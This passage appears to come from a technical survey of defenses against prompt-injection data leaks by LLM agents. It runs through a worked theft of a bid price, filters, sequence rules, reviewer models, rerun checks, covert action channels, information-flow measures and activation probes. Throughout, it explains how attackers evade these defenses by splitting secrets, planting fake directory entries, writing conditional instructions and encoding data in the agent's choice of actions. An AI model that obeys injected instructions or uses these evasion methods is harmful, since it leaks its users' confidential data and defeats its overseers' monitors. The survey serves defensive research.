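The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%), and in 95% of those the summary gave the user no sign of it. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server. The setup favored the attacker, so the study is better evidence about defenses than about how often current agents leak data.

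Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. The agent contacted the attacker in 99% of runs when told to send the secret whole and 77% when told to split it. The first request contained recognizable sensitive data in 97% of runs with whole secrets and 26% with split ones. The exact figures for split secrets are doubtful because Lan and colleagues report a lower rate for the first three requests together (16%) than for the first alone, which is impossible under their own definition.

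They tested defenses only against whole secrets, with 30 runs for each:

| Defense | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags and instruction | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of four domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
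| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the most convincing, because the agent tried to send the secret every time and the list stopped it every time. The address filter blocked paths containing "collect", a word used in the attack that an attacker could easily change. The results for the last two filters are odd, because a filter that inspects finished requests shouldn't affect how often the model writes them. Something else may have differed between those runs.

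Splitting the data would probably defeat the last filter, which ignores values of ten characters or fewer. The pieces in the researchers' example have four characters each. Splitting wouldn't defeat the allowlist, because every piece goes to the same forbidden destination.

### One label for the whole session

A monitor can also apply rules to sequences of calls, such as "send nothing outside after reading a confidential file". *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses rules like this to block combinations of calls that would each be allowed alone. The system was correct on all 20 test scenarios, but that is a small test.

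This rule is a coarse taint tracker, with one label for the entire session:

```
session := public
after each read:           session := session ⊔ label of the data
before each outside send:  allow only if session = public
```

The label can rise but never fall. Like FIDES without its variables, the rule treats everything the agent does after opening the bid file as possibly based on the price. It therefore stops a paraphrased, translated or encoded price. If `fetch_url` counts as sending, it also stops the agent from revealing the price by choosing between two web pages. It stops much else too:

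| After the assistant opens the bid file | Rule | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email the price to the stranger | Blocks | Yes |
| Email the price to the outside lawyers | Blocks | No, the employee asked for it |
| Email a café about lunch | Blocks | No |
| Email the price to the manager | Allows | Yes |

The rule doesn't take into account who asked for an email or who may read the file. *Ghost in the Agent* makes a similar objection to rules about paths between tools, because a rule that flags any report written after reading a web page will flag ordinary research. Starting a new session would clear the label and unblock the lunch email, but it would also unblock any notes about the price that the agent had saved, unless the software labeled those notes.

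*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o. Its five general rules required approval before risky actions, such as sending data or money. AgentDojo records no approvals, so the rules flagged every action that needed one. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

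A narrower rule flagged an email only if the recipient hadn't appeared earlier as a contact, participant or sender in a tool's results. In the office tasks, this reduced the number of harmless runs flagged from seven of 46 to five, but detection also fell from 42.5% to 39.2%. An attacker could defeat the rule by planting a line that looked like a directory entry, which worked in 99% of the runs the rule would otherwise have flagged. Accepting only addresses from lookups the agent had made prevented this without lowering detection.

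The takeover example suggests another gap in the rule. If the stranger asks for the price to be sent to the address they wrote from, the rule would apparently treat them as known, because `read_mail` has already listed them as a sender. Counting only people in the company's address book as known would be safer.

Sequence rules work better when a business procedure has a fixed order. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made customer-service agents follow rules such as identifying a customer before opening an order. Their software checks each call as the model generates it and makes the model try again if the call breaks a rule. This guarantees compliance only with rules that someone has written down. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and it completed slightly more tasks.

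### Does the call serve the user's request?

A second language model can compare each call with what the user asked for. *The Task Shield* (2024), an early version of this idea, uses the second model to score how much a call contributes to the user's task.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses a check like this by default for individual and team subscribers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool outputs so that injected text can't reach the reviewer. It also removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something.

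In Anthropic's tests, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, which Anthropic counts as false alarms. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. At the company in the earlier example, with 10,000 calls and 10 leaks a day, it would raise about 40 false alarms and catch about nine leaks, if the leaks resembled the artificial ones. It did worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, usually because the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

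People who approve calls by hand do much worse than an automatic check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. They had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap is very large.

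The same post reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. That shows little about the reviewer, because only 0.09% succeeded without safeguards. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show more, because automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

A reviewer like this should be able to tell the lawyers from the stranger, since the employee asked for only one of the emails. But it can't check where an address came from. If the employee wrote "send it to our lawyers", an address from the company directory and one from an email signed "your new outside counsel" might look equally plausible to it. Claude Code's reviewer might also block the email to the real lawyers, because Anthropic designed it never to approve sending secrets outside the company. The company would probably have to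 list the law firm as trusted.

### Running the step again

A monitor can also test what caused a call by changing part of the context and running the model again. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, mask the user's request:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software holds it.
2. The software gives the same model everything the tools have returned, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it.
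3. If this masked run has proposed a similar call, now or at an earlier step, the software stops the agent. The call evidently didn't depend on what the user asked for.

In the theft, both runs would email the stranger, so MELON would stop the agent. In the lawyer variant, the masked run would have the bid file but no instruction to send it anywhere, so the email would go through. MELON doesn't need labels or a list of trusted firms to distinguish these cases. However, it wouldn't catch the coding assistant that leaked passwords by mistake, because the assistant wasn't following instructions from outside text.

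On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It roughly doubled the cost of running the model, and when there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. The false alarm rate was 9.28%, and every false alarm occurred when the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website.

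MELON did badly once attackers could adapt to it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave automated attackers full knowledge of the defense and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attackers' success rate against MELON rose from 0% to 82%. An attacker could, for example, write an instruction that applies only if the user has asked for an email to a manager. The agent would then have no reason to follow it in the masked run.

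AttriGuard reverses the test by keeping the user's request and rewriting the outside text to make it less commanding. An order to send a report becomes a neutral remark that, according to the text, someone should send it. If the agent no longer makes the tool call after the rewrite, AttriGuard blocks the original call. Attackers who adapted to the defense succeeded in 6.6% of the same cases, though He and colleagues were testing their own system. With Gemini, tasks took almost three times as long under AttriGuard as with no defense.

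### How much a choice can reveal

An agent can also leak a secret through its choice among harmless calls. If an observer can distinguish *k* actions at each of *n* steps, there are *k*ⁿ possible sequences, so the observer can learn at most:

log₂(*k*ⁿ) = *n* · log₂ *k* bits

An agent that chooses one of eight actions at each of five steps can produce 32,768 different sequences, which can carry 5 × 3 = 15 bits. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits, so five visits, each to one of eight innocuous web pages, are enough to reveal it.

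Real agents make few mistakes. When *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested this channel, the observer recovered the secret with 93.8% accuracy, and 3.6% of the bits were wrong. If such errors were independent, five choices among eight would carry about 11.6 bits instead of 15, so an attacker would need at least one more choice to get the whole code reliably. The number, order, timing and size of requests can also carry information. For example, an agent that always visits the same eight pages can convey up to 15.3 bits through their order, because there are 40,320 possible orders.

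A company can lower the ceiling in several ways:

| Restriction | Possible sequences | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (eight actions, five steps) | 32,768 | 15 bits |
| Rate limit of three steps | 512 | 9 bits |
| Only two kinds of action distinguishable | 32 | 5 bits |
| Both restrictions | 8 | 3 bits |
| Plan fixed before the agent reads the secret | 1 | 0 bits |

Nine bits would still narrow the 10,000 codes to about 20. A rate limit also has to apply across sessions, or the agent can continue the next day. The company could make actions harder to distinguish by fetching pages through a shared cache, so that the pages' owners couldn't tell which one the agent had chosen.

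An agent following a fixed plan can't choose its actions, but the plan may contain a loop that runs a secret number of times, and anyone who can count the resulting requests learns that number. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends capping such loops or combining the repeated requests into one. A cap of seven still allows eight possible counts, including zero, so the count can reveal up to three bits.

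*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) proposes keeping a running account of how much information an agent's outgoing messages could still carry. This makes most sense for short secrets such as codes and prices, because leaking a one-page memo by choosing among eight actions would take hundreds of calls.

### Holding the call

A check on a fully written tool call comes after the model has decided what to do but before any software runs the call. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) calls this pre-action review. If the software can hold the call, the check still comes in time, because the bid price hasn't left the company.

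The check fails if the action has already started, which can happen with tools that run on the model provider's servers. If an answer appears word by word, the browser may load an image before the model finishes writing. A single call can also start a program that makes hundreds of web requests, so the software would have to hold each request separately. A warning before the model writes the call could help in some of these cases.

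Sequence rules may also give a warning too late to prevent a leak. In the AgentDojo attacks that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, the general rules gave a warning before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases and only at that call in another 17.7%. A monitor that holds calls for checking could stop the harmful call in both groups, but one that reads the log afterwards would be too late to stop it in the second. If an agent sends out a secret in pieces, some may leave before the rules detect a pattern.

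Blocking one call also doesn't stop the agent from trying another. Claude Code tells the agent that the reviewer refused and lets it look for a safer approach, which makes false alarms less disruptive. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If each attempt by a hijacked agent had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be about 16%.

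## Can the flow of information through the model be measured?

Researchers can estimate which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, and the better estimates remove many unnecessary restrictions. But no estimate can prove that a secret had no influence. Some systems therefore run the model again without the data it apparently didn't need, so that a wrong estimate makes the answer worse rather than leaking the secret.

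Measuring the flow is worth trying because of label creep, which blocks even an email to a café about lunch once the takeover assistant has opened the bid file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes passing labels through a language model as an open problem and concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. If software could show that the bid file had not influenced the lunch email, it could let the email go.

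### Writing the answer again with less

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of documents that the answer needed. Suppose the assistant has read the bid file and a public restaurant guide when the employee asks for the lunch email. The software would do this:

1. It lets the model write an email using both documents.
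2. It tries a less restrictive label, "public", and removes every document with a stricter one. The bid file goes.
3. It measures how likely the model would be to write the same email from what remains.
4. If the email is almost as likely as before, the software has the model write a new one from the remaining documents alone. It labels the new email "public" and discards the old one.

Step 3 uses perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. If removing the bid file lowers that mean from 0.50 to 0.48, perplexity rises from 2.00 to 2.08. This is within the rise of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues allowed in their tests with agents, so the bid file's label would be removed.

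The safety comes from step 4, where the model that writes the new email isn't given the bid file. Even if an attacker fools the perplexity test, that model can't copy the price from the file.

Mistakes produce bad answers instead. Suppose the employee asks for a 300-token letter to the outside lawyers, and three of those tokens are the bid price. Without the bid file, the model might give each of those three a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.50, while the other 297 stay at 0.50. Perplexity would rise only from 2.00 to 2.13, within the tolerance, so the software would drop the file. The lawyers would then get a letter with no price or, worse, an invented one.

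The guarantee also leaves a small gap. The software reads the restricted documents to decide whether it can do without them, so whether an email is sent can depend on a secret. This is an implicit flow of the kind Denning warned about, in which the label itself can reveal information. With two possible labels, it reveals at most one bit per answer.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. One test had 64 questions about fictional people's records, each with 14 documents that all had different labels. The method found exactly the right combinations of labels for 86% of the questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 2% of the questions with the small version of Llama 2 and 13% with the large one.

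News articles were harder. A less restrictive label was possible for 647 questions, and the method found it for 57% of them with the small model and 39% with the large one. In roughly a fifth of the cases where it relaxed a label, it had dropped a label that mattered. In both tests the software scored the correct answer from the dataset, which is easier than scoring whatever the model wrote. In a small test with 40 agent conversations and the model's own answers, the method improved the label in at least 17 of the 20 cases where that was possible.

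Two labels add little computation, but the number of label combinations can double with each new label. Fourteen documents with separate labels have 16,384 combinations, though the search usually skips most of them. An attacker can also add distracting text that makes it impossible to improve the label. This doesn't leak anything, but it blocks useful work. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could accommodate this kind of label propagation, but they left it out for simplicity.

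### Masking data before the model acts

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to tool calls. Before each step, a screener predicts which regions of the conversation the agent will need. The software combines the labels of those regions and masks every region whose label is more restrictive than the combined one. The model then chooses a tool call, and the software asks the user to confirm it if the combined label breaks the company's policy for that tool.

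They built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the conversation, with each region marked, and lists the relevant regions. The other uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The agent first drafts its next message. A small open model then processes the conversation and the draft, and the software multiplies each attention weight by how sensitive the model's prediction is to that weight. This estimates how much removing a given input token would lower the draft's probability under the small model. A small neural network uses these scores to classify each region as relevant or not.

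The scores separate relevant from irrelevant regions only roughly. On a scale from 0 to 1, most of the irrelevant data scored below 0.2, but 14% of the relevant data also did when the agent ran on GPT-4o, and 44% did when it ran on Claude. The finished classifier was right 81% of the time on test data. Zhong and colleagues trained it on cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark they then used to evaluate the whole system.

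On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. The agent completed almost as many tasks under attack as it did with no defense, but without attacks its completion rate fell by 10% with the model-based screener and 7.4% with the attention-based one. In the Slack tasks, completion dropped to 22% and 33% respectively, because many of those tasks require the agent to act on untrusted websites. The tests skipped suspicious calls instead of asking a user, so the agent might complete more tasks in a real deployment.

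The researchers also wrote 37 privacy tests involving shopping, payments and flight bookings. A good system should ask before a tool call uses private data, and otherwise proceed without asking.

| Method | Asked needlessly | Withheld private data that the task needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume every call uses all private data | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| Mask all private data | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
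| Model-based screener | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| Attention-based screener | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

The attention-based screener did worse when it had to identify exactly which kinds of private data a call used. It was right 57.3% of the time, barely better than assuming that every call used every kind (56.7%). The model-based screener was right 70.0% of the time. Each screener roughly doubled the time and cost of a task.

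Zhong and colleagues say that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security, because the model never sees data more restricted than the label it ends up with. This holds for copying a secret, but implicit flows remain a gap, as before, because the screener itself reads everything. The claim also depends on complete labels. RTBAS treats unlabeled data as public and trusted, so it wouldn't protect an unlabeled bid file. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend the opposite default.

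### Tracing a leak afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, an auditor that reads the log of a finished run and tries to identify which sources influenced which sinks. It doesn't rerun or restrict the agent.

NeuroTaint first looks for the source's content in the arguments of the later tool call. It adds a unique code to each source and checks whether the code appears in the call, then measures how much text the source and the call share. If neither test finds a match, it compares their meanings, using a model that turns each text into a vector. It repeats this comparison on small chunks in case a long page contains only one relevant paragraph.

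When none of this finds a match, NeuroTaint checks whether the source caused the call without appearing in it. It replaces the source in the agent's history with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and has a second model predict whether the agent would still have made the call. MELON and AttriGuard run a similar test by rerunning the agent itself. Prediction takes less compute than a rerun, but the result is only the second model's opinion.

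NeuroTaint also stores labels alongside anything the agent saves to memory. If the assistant made notes about the bid price on Monday and emailed them on Thursday, an auditor could still connect the email to the bid file.

The researchers built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Information flows from the source to the sink in half of them. They summarized accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real flows that raise an alarm):

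F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES, as tested | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Raising an alarm every time (calculated) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

This compares systems with different purposes. FIDES checks each call before it runs and, by design, blocks any call for which it can't rule out a forbidden flow, while NeuroTaint explains calls that have already happened. A system designed to prevent leaks should accept some false alarms so that it misses very few leaks. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it suits an auditing tool better.

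The low recall is still surprising, because FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it should miss very little within a session if the sources are labeled. In one TaintBench example, a poisoned search result contains instructions for the agent to submit its findings to an attacker's site. Reading that result would make the whole conversation untrusted, so FIDES's trusted-call rule would block the submission. *Ghost in the Agent* nevertheless lists this as a case FIDES can't detect, on the grounds that the call need not contain anything from the search result. The tested version raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. A problem with how the researchers connected FIDES to those frameworks seems more likely than a weakness in the method.

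The comparison is fairer for data saved in one session and used in another. NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 such flows and FIDES found five. NeuroTaint and FIDES were nearly tied on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that test for unsafe actions.

NeuroTaint mistakes similarity for influence. It wrongly flagged all 14 TaintBench scenarios in which the agent's output covers the same topic as a source but doesn't derive from it. These are only 7% of the harmless scenarios, so they hardly affect the overall precision. But at a company preparing a takeover, much of the harmless mail may be about the same subjects as the confidential files and could be wrongly flagged too.

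A second model can remove many of these false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged, it rejected all 16 false ones and kept 179 of the 187 real ones. The reviewer had instructions to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive, which probably made the task easier.

Recall also depends on the agent. It fell from 0.935 with GPT-4.1 mini to 0.547 with Opus 4.6, partly because the stronger model sometimes refused to make the tool call. TaintBench still counts those scenarios as flows, so some of the apparent misses are cases where no data leaked.

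An audit adds only about a quarter of a second per run, but it comes too late to stop an email. A company can still use it to find out which file leaked and by what route.

### Nudging the input

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence inside the model instead of comparing texts. The method, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), makes tiny random changes to one part of the prompt and calculates how much an observer could learn about those changes from the next token.

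A model begins by turning each token into a vector called an embedding. GIF takes the embeddings of a span, such as the tokens of "$48.50", and adds a small random nudge *u*. Each coordinate of *u* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ. Everything else in the prompt stays fixed. GIF then follows the nudge through the model:

1. The activation at the output position changes by about *Ju*. The Jacobian, *J*, is a table of how fast each number in the activation changes with each number in the span's embeddings.
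2. The model's final layer, a matrix *W*, turns activations into a score for every possible next token. Those scores change by about *WJu*.
3. The scores determine the probabilities *p* of the next token. A matrix *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. It ignores a change that raises every score equally and gives little weight to tokens that the model would almost never choose.

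Combining these steps gives one matrix for the span:

*M* = *J*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*FWJ*

The nudge *u* moves the next-token distribution by approximately ½*u*ᵀ*Mu*, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. Each eigenvalue of *M*, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on, gives the strength of the effect in the direction of its eigenvector. If an eigenvalue is 0, a small nudge in that direction has no effect to second order.

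To turn this into an amount of information, Štorek and colleagues replace the model with a simpler channel that has the same *M*. The channel multiplies the nudge by a matrix and adds random noise. The information that passes through it has an exact formula, which they call the capacity:

capacity = ½ · [log₂(1 + τλ₁) + log₂(1 + τλ₂) + …] bits

Finding every eigenvalue is expensive, but log(1 + *z*) is never greater than *z*, so there is a simpler upper limit on the capacity that needs only the sum of the eigenvalues:

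capacity ≤ τ · (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) / (2 ln 2) bits

Suppose τ = 0.5 and the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 0:

| Eigenvalue λ | 1 + τλ | Contribution to capacity | Contribution to linear bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 5 | 1.16 bits | 2.89 bits |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.29 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Total | | 1.45 bits | 3.25 bits |

The linear bound is more than twice the capacity here, mostly because of the large eigenvalue. The two get closer as τ shrinks.

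Štorek and colleagues illustrate the measure with a hiring assistant. An applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant follows it. GIF assigns 82 bits to the instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. The ranking shows which text most influenced the recommendation, but the figures depend on the size of the nudge the researchers chose, so they don't measure how much text leaked.

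### What the theorem covers

For a fixed prompt, span and output position, let *U* be the random nudge and *Y* the next token. The true flow is their mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*), which is how much seeing *Y* tells an observer about *U*, on average. The theorem is:

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ capacity + *o*(τ) as τ → 0

The term *o*(τ) stands for an error that, divided by τ, goes to zero as τ goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the model is smooth enough near the prompt that the error in the approximation *Ju* is at most a constant times the square of the nudge's length, for small enough nudges.

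The proof starts from the true flow, which is the average divergence between the nudged distributions and their mean. Replacing that mean with the original distribution can only increase the result. Averaging ½*u*ᵀ*Mu* over the random nudges then gives τ/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues, plus an error that vanishes faster than τ. The eigenvalue term differs from the capacity by at most a constant times τ². The proof checker Lean has verified the argument, which rules out mistakes in the mathematics but doesn't show that any particular model meets the smoothness assumption.

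The theorem describes how quickly information starts to flow as the nudge grows from zero. It doesn't limit the flow for a nudge of a given size or what happens when one secret replaces another.

Consider a toy model that reads the bid price as a single number *x* and answers whether it is above $50. Let the log-odds of "yes" be 10(*x* − 50). At $52, the model says "yes" with near certainty, and a tiny change in the price makes almost no difference. The matrix *M* is a single number:

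*M* = 10² · *p*(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.0000002

With τ = 0.5, the capacity is less than a ten-millionth of a bit. But the model would have said "no" if the price had been $48, so an observer who thought $48 and $52 equally likely learns one bit from the answer. Even the random nudges with τ = 0.5 occasionally push the price below $50, and by my calculation the true flow from them is about 0.02 bits, far above the capacity. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the excess vanishes faster than τ as τ goes to zero.

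A monitor that sees only one run of a branching program has the same difficulty. A model also receives real prices as tokens with separate embeddings, and the embedding for another price may lie well outside the region where the approximation holds.

Nor does the theorem cover a whole conversation. It applies to one next token, with the rest of the prompt fixed, and several things can get around that:

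- An email has many tokens, and an agent can make many calls. Each may reveal a little.
- If the assistant first summarizes the bid file and then copies the price from its summary, the file may have almost no direct influence on the email. The software would have to label the summary too.
- If the price appears twice in the prompt, nudging one copy may have little effect because the model can read the other.

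### How well GIF finds leaks

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF with six open models on AgentDojo, on MSB (a benchmark of attacks through MCP tools) and on AgentDAM, which tests whether web agents disclose private information while using GitLab, Reddit and shopping sites. For each tool call, they ranked the earlier tokens by influence and measured what share of the top 50 belonged to an injected instruction or to private data. They then checked whether that share was higher in runs where the agent broke the rules.

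The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the six models. The second method is simpler and measures only the effect on the token the model chose. The third is the researchers' own version of the attention method from RTBAS.

| Benchmark | GIF | Effect on chosen token | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (injection) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MSB (injection) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (privacy) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

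GIF does much better than attention on average, though attention scored higher on AgentDojo with Google's Gemma 4 (0.94 against 0.80). GIF barely beats the simpler method, which has no comparable theorem, so the theorem doesn't explain much of the accuracy. GIF's weakest result is on privacy, which matters most for leaks. A run that disclosed private data would score below a harmless run about a quarter of the time. The test also used the benchmarks' own records of which tokens were injected or private. A company could identify private tokens from its labels, but it wouldn't know in advance which tokens were an attack.

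The researchers used the scores only to rank tokens, and they ranked them by the estimated sum of eigenvalues rather than by the capacity. Nobody has yet shown that blocking anything above a set limit, such as two bits, would work.

Influence also can't determine whether a flow is allowed. For example, the bid price should strongly influence the email to the lawyers. Štorek and colleagues therefore give a language model the one to three most influential spans, the user's task and the proposed action, and have it judge whether the flow is allowed. Across their tests, this performed between 0.97 and 1.22 times as well as having the same model read the full log. On AgentDojo and MSB, showing the model only the top span cut its token use by 63% to 73%. On AgentDAM the reduction was only about a fifth, because those logs contain less irrelevant text.

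### Cost and small substitutes

Calculating *M* exactly takes thousands of backward passes through the model for each output token. GIF instead sends a few random vectors through the model and back to estimate the sum of the eigenvalues. In a test on 150 tokens, even the setting that used the least computation ranked the inputs almost exactly as the full calculation did, with a correlation of 0.957. The sizes of the scores were less reliable, with a relative error of 36% at the setting that used the most computation. Getting within 10% of the true sum with 99% confidence would take 402 random vectors, according to the paper's formula.

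GIF found influential tokens at a lower cost than a large language model, and usually more accurately. On samples from the three benchmarks, it cost $15.98 on average, compared with $147.90 for GPT-5.5, and had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.87, when both listed 50 tokens.

A company that uses a closed model can't run these calculations on it, but a small open model may be a good enough substitute. Štorek and colleagues used Qwen 3 0.6B to analyze runs by Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 120B, which are up to 200 times larger. The F1 of the final decisions changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the small Llama 2 identified the necessary documents as well as the large one.

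This is convenient, but the small model giving the same ranking suggests that the scores mostly reflect how the texts relate to each other, and little that is specific to how the large model produced its answer. The scores could therefore miss a leak caused by a peculiarity of the large model. The theorem would apply only to the small model.

### When a score of zero is safe

Štorek and colleagues describe an agent that turned a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment, which included a neighbor's name but not his address. GIF gave the address a flow of zero, while the attention method gave it 9%. The toy model shows why a score near zero doesn't prove that nothing flowed, although the researchers say this result shows GIF can certify it. The address could have affected the comment without appearing in it.

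*Sightline* (November 2026) proves, again with Lean, that an input affects a transformer's output, to first order, only through the attention that reads it, so an input that no attention reads has no first-order effect. It also proves that weak attention or low sensitivity doesn't guarantee that an input has no influence. When used to assign labels for an agent, *Sightline* removes about half of the labels from inputs that don't affect the output.

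Removing those labels would let more ordinary email through, but a company also needs to know how often the software removes a label from an input that mattered. The company could reduce that risk by using the score to choose what to mask and then running the model again without that data, as Siddiqui and colleagues do. If the software wrongly decided that the bid price was irrelevant, the lawyers would get a bad letter, but the price wouldn't leave the company under a public label.

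## Do activations reveal that an agent has read an injected instruction?

Activations usually reveal that an agent has just read an injected instruction. Simple probes on open models can detect this and score very well on benchmarks, but much of that score can come from cues such as the length of the text and how far the conversation has got. Training on better-matched examples removes many of the resulting false alarms. Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect only that untrusted instructions are present, not whether the agent has any confidential data to leak.

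### Before and after reading

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compared a model's activations before and after it read outside text. Their software gives the model the user's request alone and records the activation at the last token. It then does the same with the request and the outside text together, and subtracts:

Δ = activation after reading − activation before reading

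A linear probe on Δ detected injected instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.99 on six models. The researchers trained it on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested it on attacks that were not in its training data.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also checked whether the probe was reacting to questions of any kind. Some test texts included an instruction to answer a question, while others contained the same question as ordinary prose ("you may be wondering"). On one small model, a probe on layer 7 scored 0.577, little better than guessing, but a probe on layer 15 scored 0.989. They still say it is unclear what the activations capture. In other tests, even probes on early layers detected the injections, which suggests that the probes may partly detect changes in the text's structure.

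These tests used one request and one block of text, but an agent may read dozens of tool results, and only one of them may contain an attack.

### Training a probe on agents

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B (2 billion parameters) to Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). They ran the models on AgentDojo with four task environments, four sets of system instructions and six ways of phrasing the attack. This gave 92 usable combinations and about 60,000 runs for each model except Kimi K3, which had about 15,000.

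They trained each probe as follows:

1. They found every point in a run where the model was about to write something. They labeled the point *y* = 1 if the latest tool result contained injected text, and *y* = 0 if it didn't.
2. They recorded the activation *h* from one layer, at the end of the prompt, where control tokens open the model's turn. The model had read everything by then but had written nothing.
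3. The probe turned *h* into a probability *p* of exposure, using a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

4. They adjusted *w* and *b* to make the average loss over all *N* examples as small as possible:

loss = −(1/*N*) · Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

An exposed point adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, but 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer.

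The label marks exposure alone, whether or not the agent obeys. In the theft of the bid price, the labels would be:

| What the assistant has just read | Label | Its next call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The employee's request | 0 | `read_mail` |
| The week's mail, including the stranger's email | 1 | `search_files` for the bid price |
| The bid file | 0 | `send_mail` to the stranger |
| Confirmation of that email | 0 | `send_mail` to the manager |

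The label is already back to 0 when the assistant writes the call that leaks the price. A monitor using this probe would therefore have to store the alarm from the previous step.

Dong and colleagues also tried other labels on Qwen3-8B. Predicting the unsafe call was harder than detecting exposure to the injected instruction. The exposure probe's AUROC was between 0.959 and 0.976, depending on the test set, but AUROC fell to between 0.825 and 0.891 when the label was whether the attack eventually succeeded.

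### Unfamiliar attacks and languages

The probes were trained on eight of the 92 combinations. The strictest test used 16 others, in which the task environment, the attack's phrasing and the system instructions were all new. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the eight models, while random directions in the activations averaged between 0.46 and 0.59.

These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the strict test itself to choose which layer to report. The best layer varied from the 2nd of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to the 92nd of 93 in Kimi K3. A company would have to use separate data to choose a layer for its own model.

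The Qwen3-8B probe also did well on other tests:

| Test | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Strictest AgentDojo test | 0.976 |
| Two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn | 0.965 |
| Trained in English, tested in Chinese | 0.940 |
| Trained in Chinese, tested in English | 0.953 |
| Attacks rewritten until they succeeded | 0.999 |
| Attacks telling the model not to encode its awareness of them | 1.000 |

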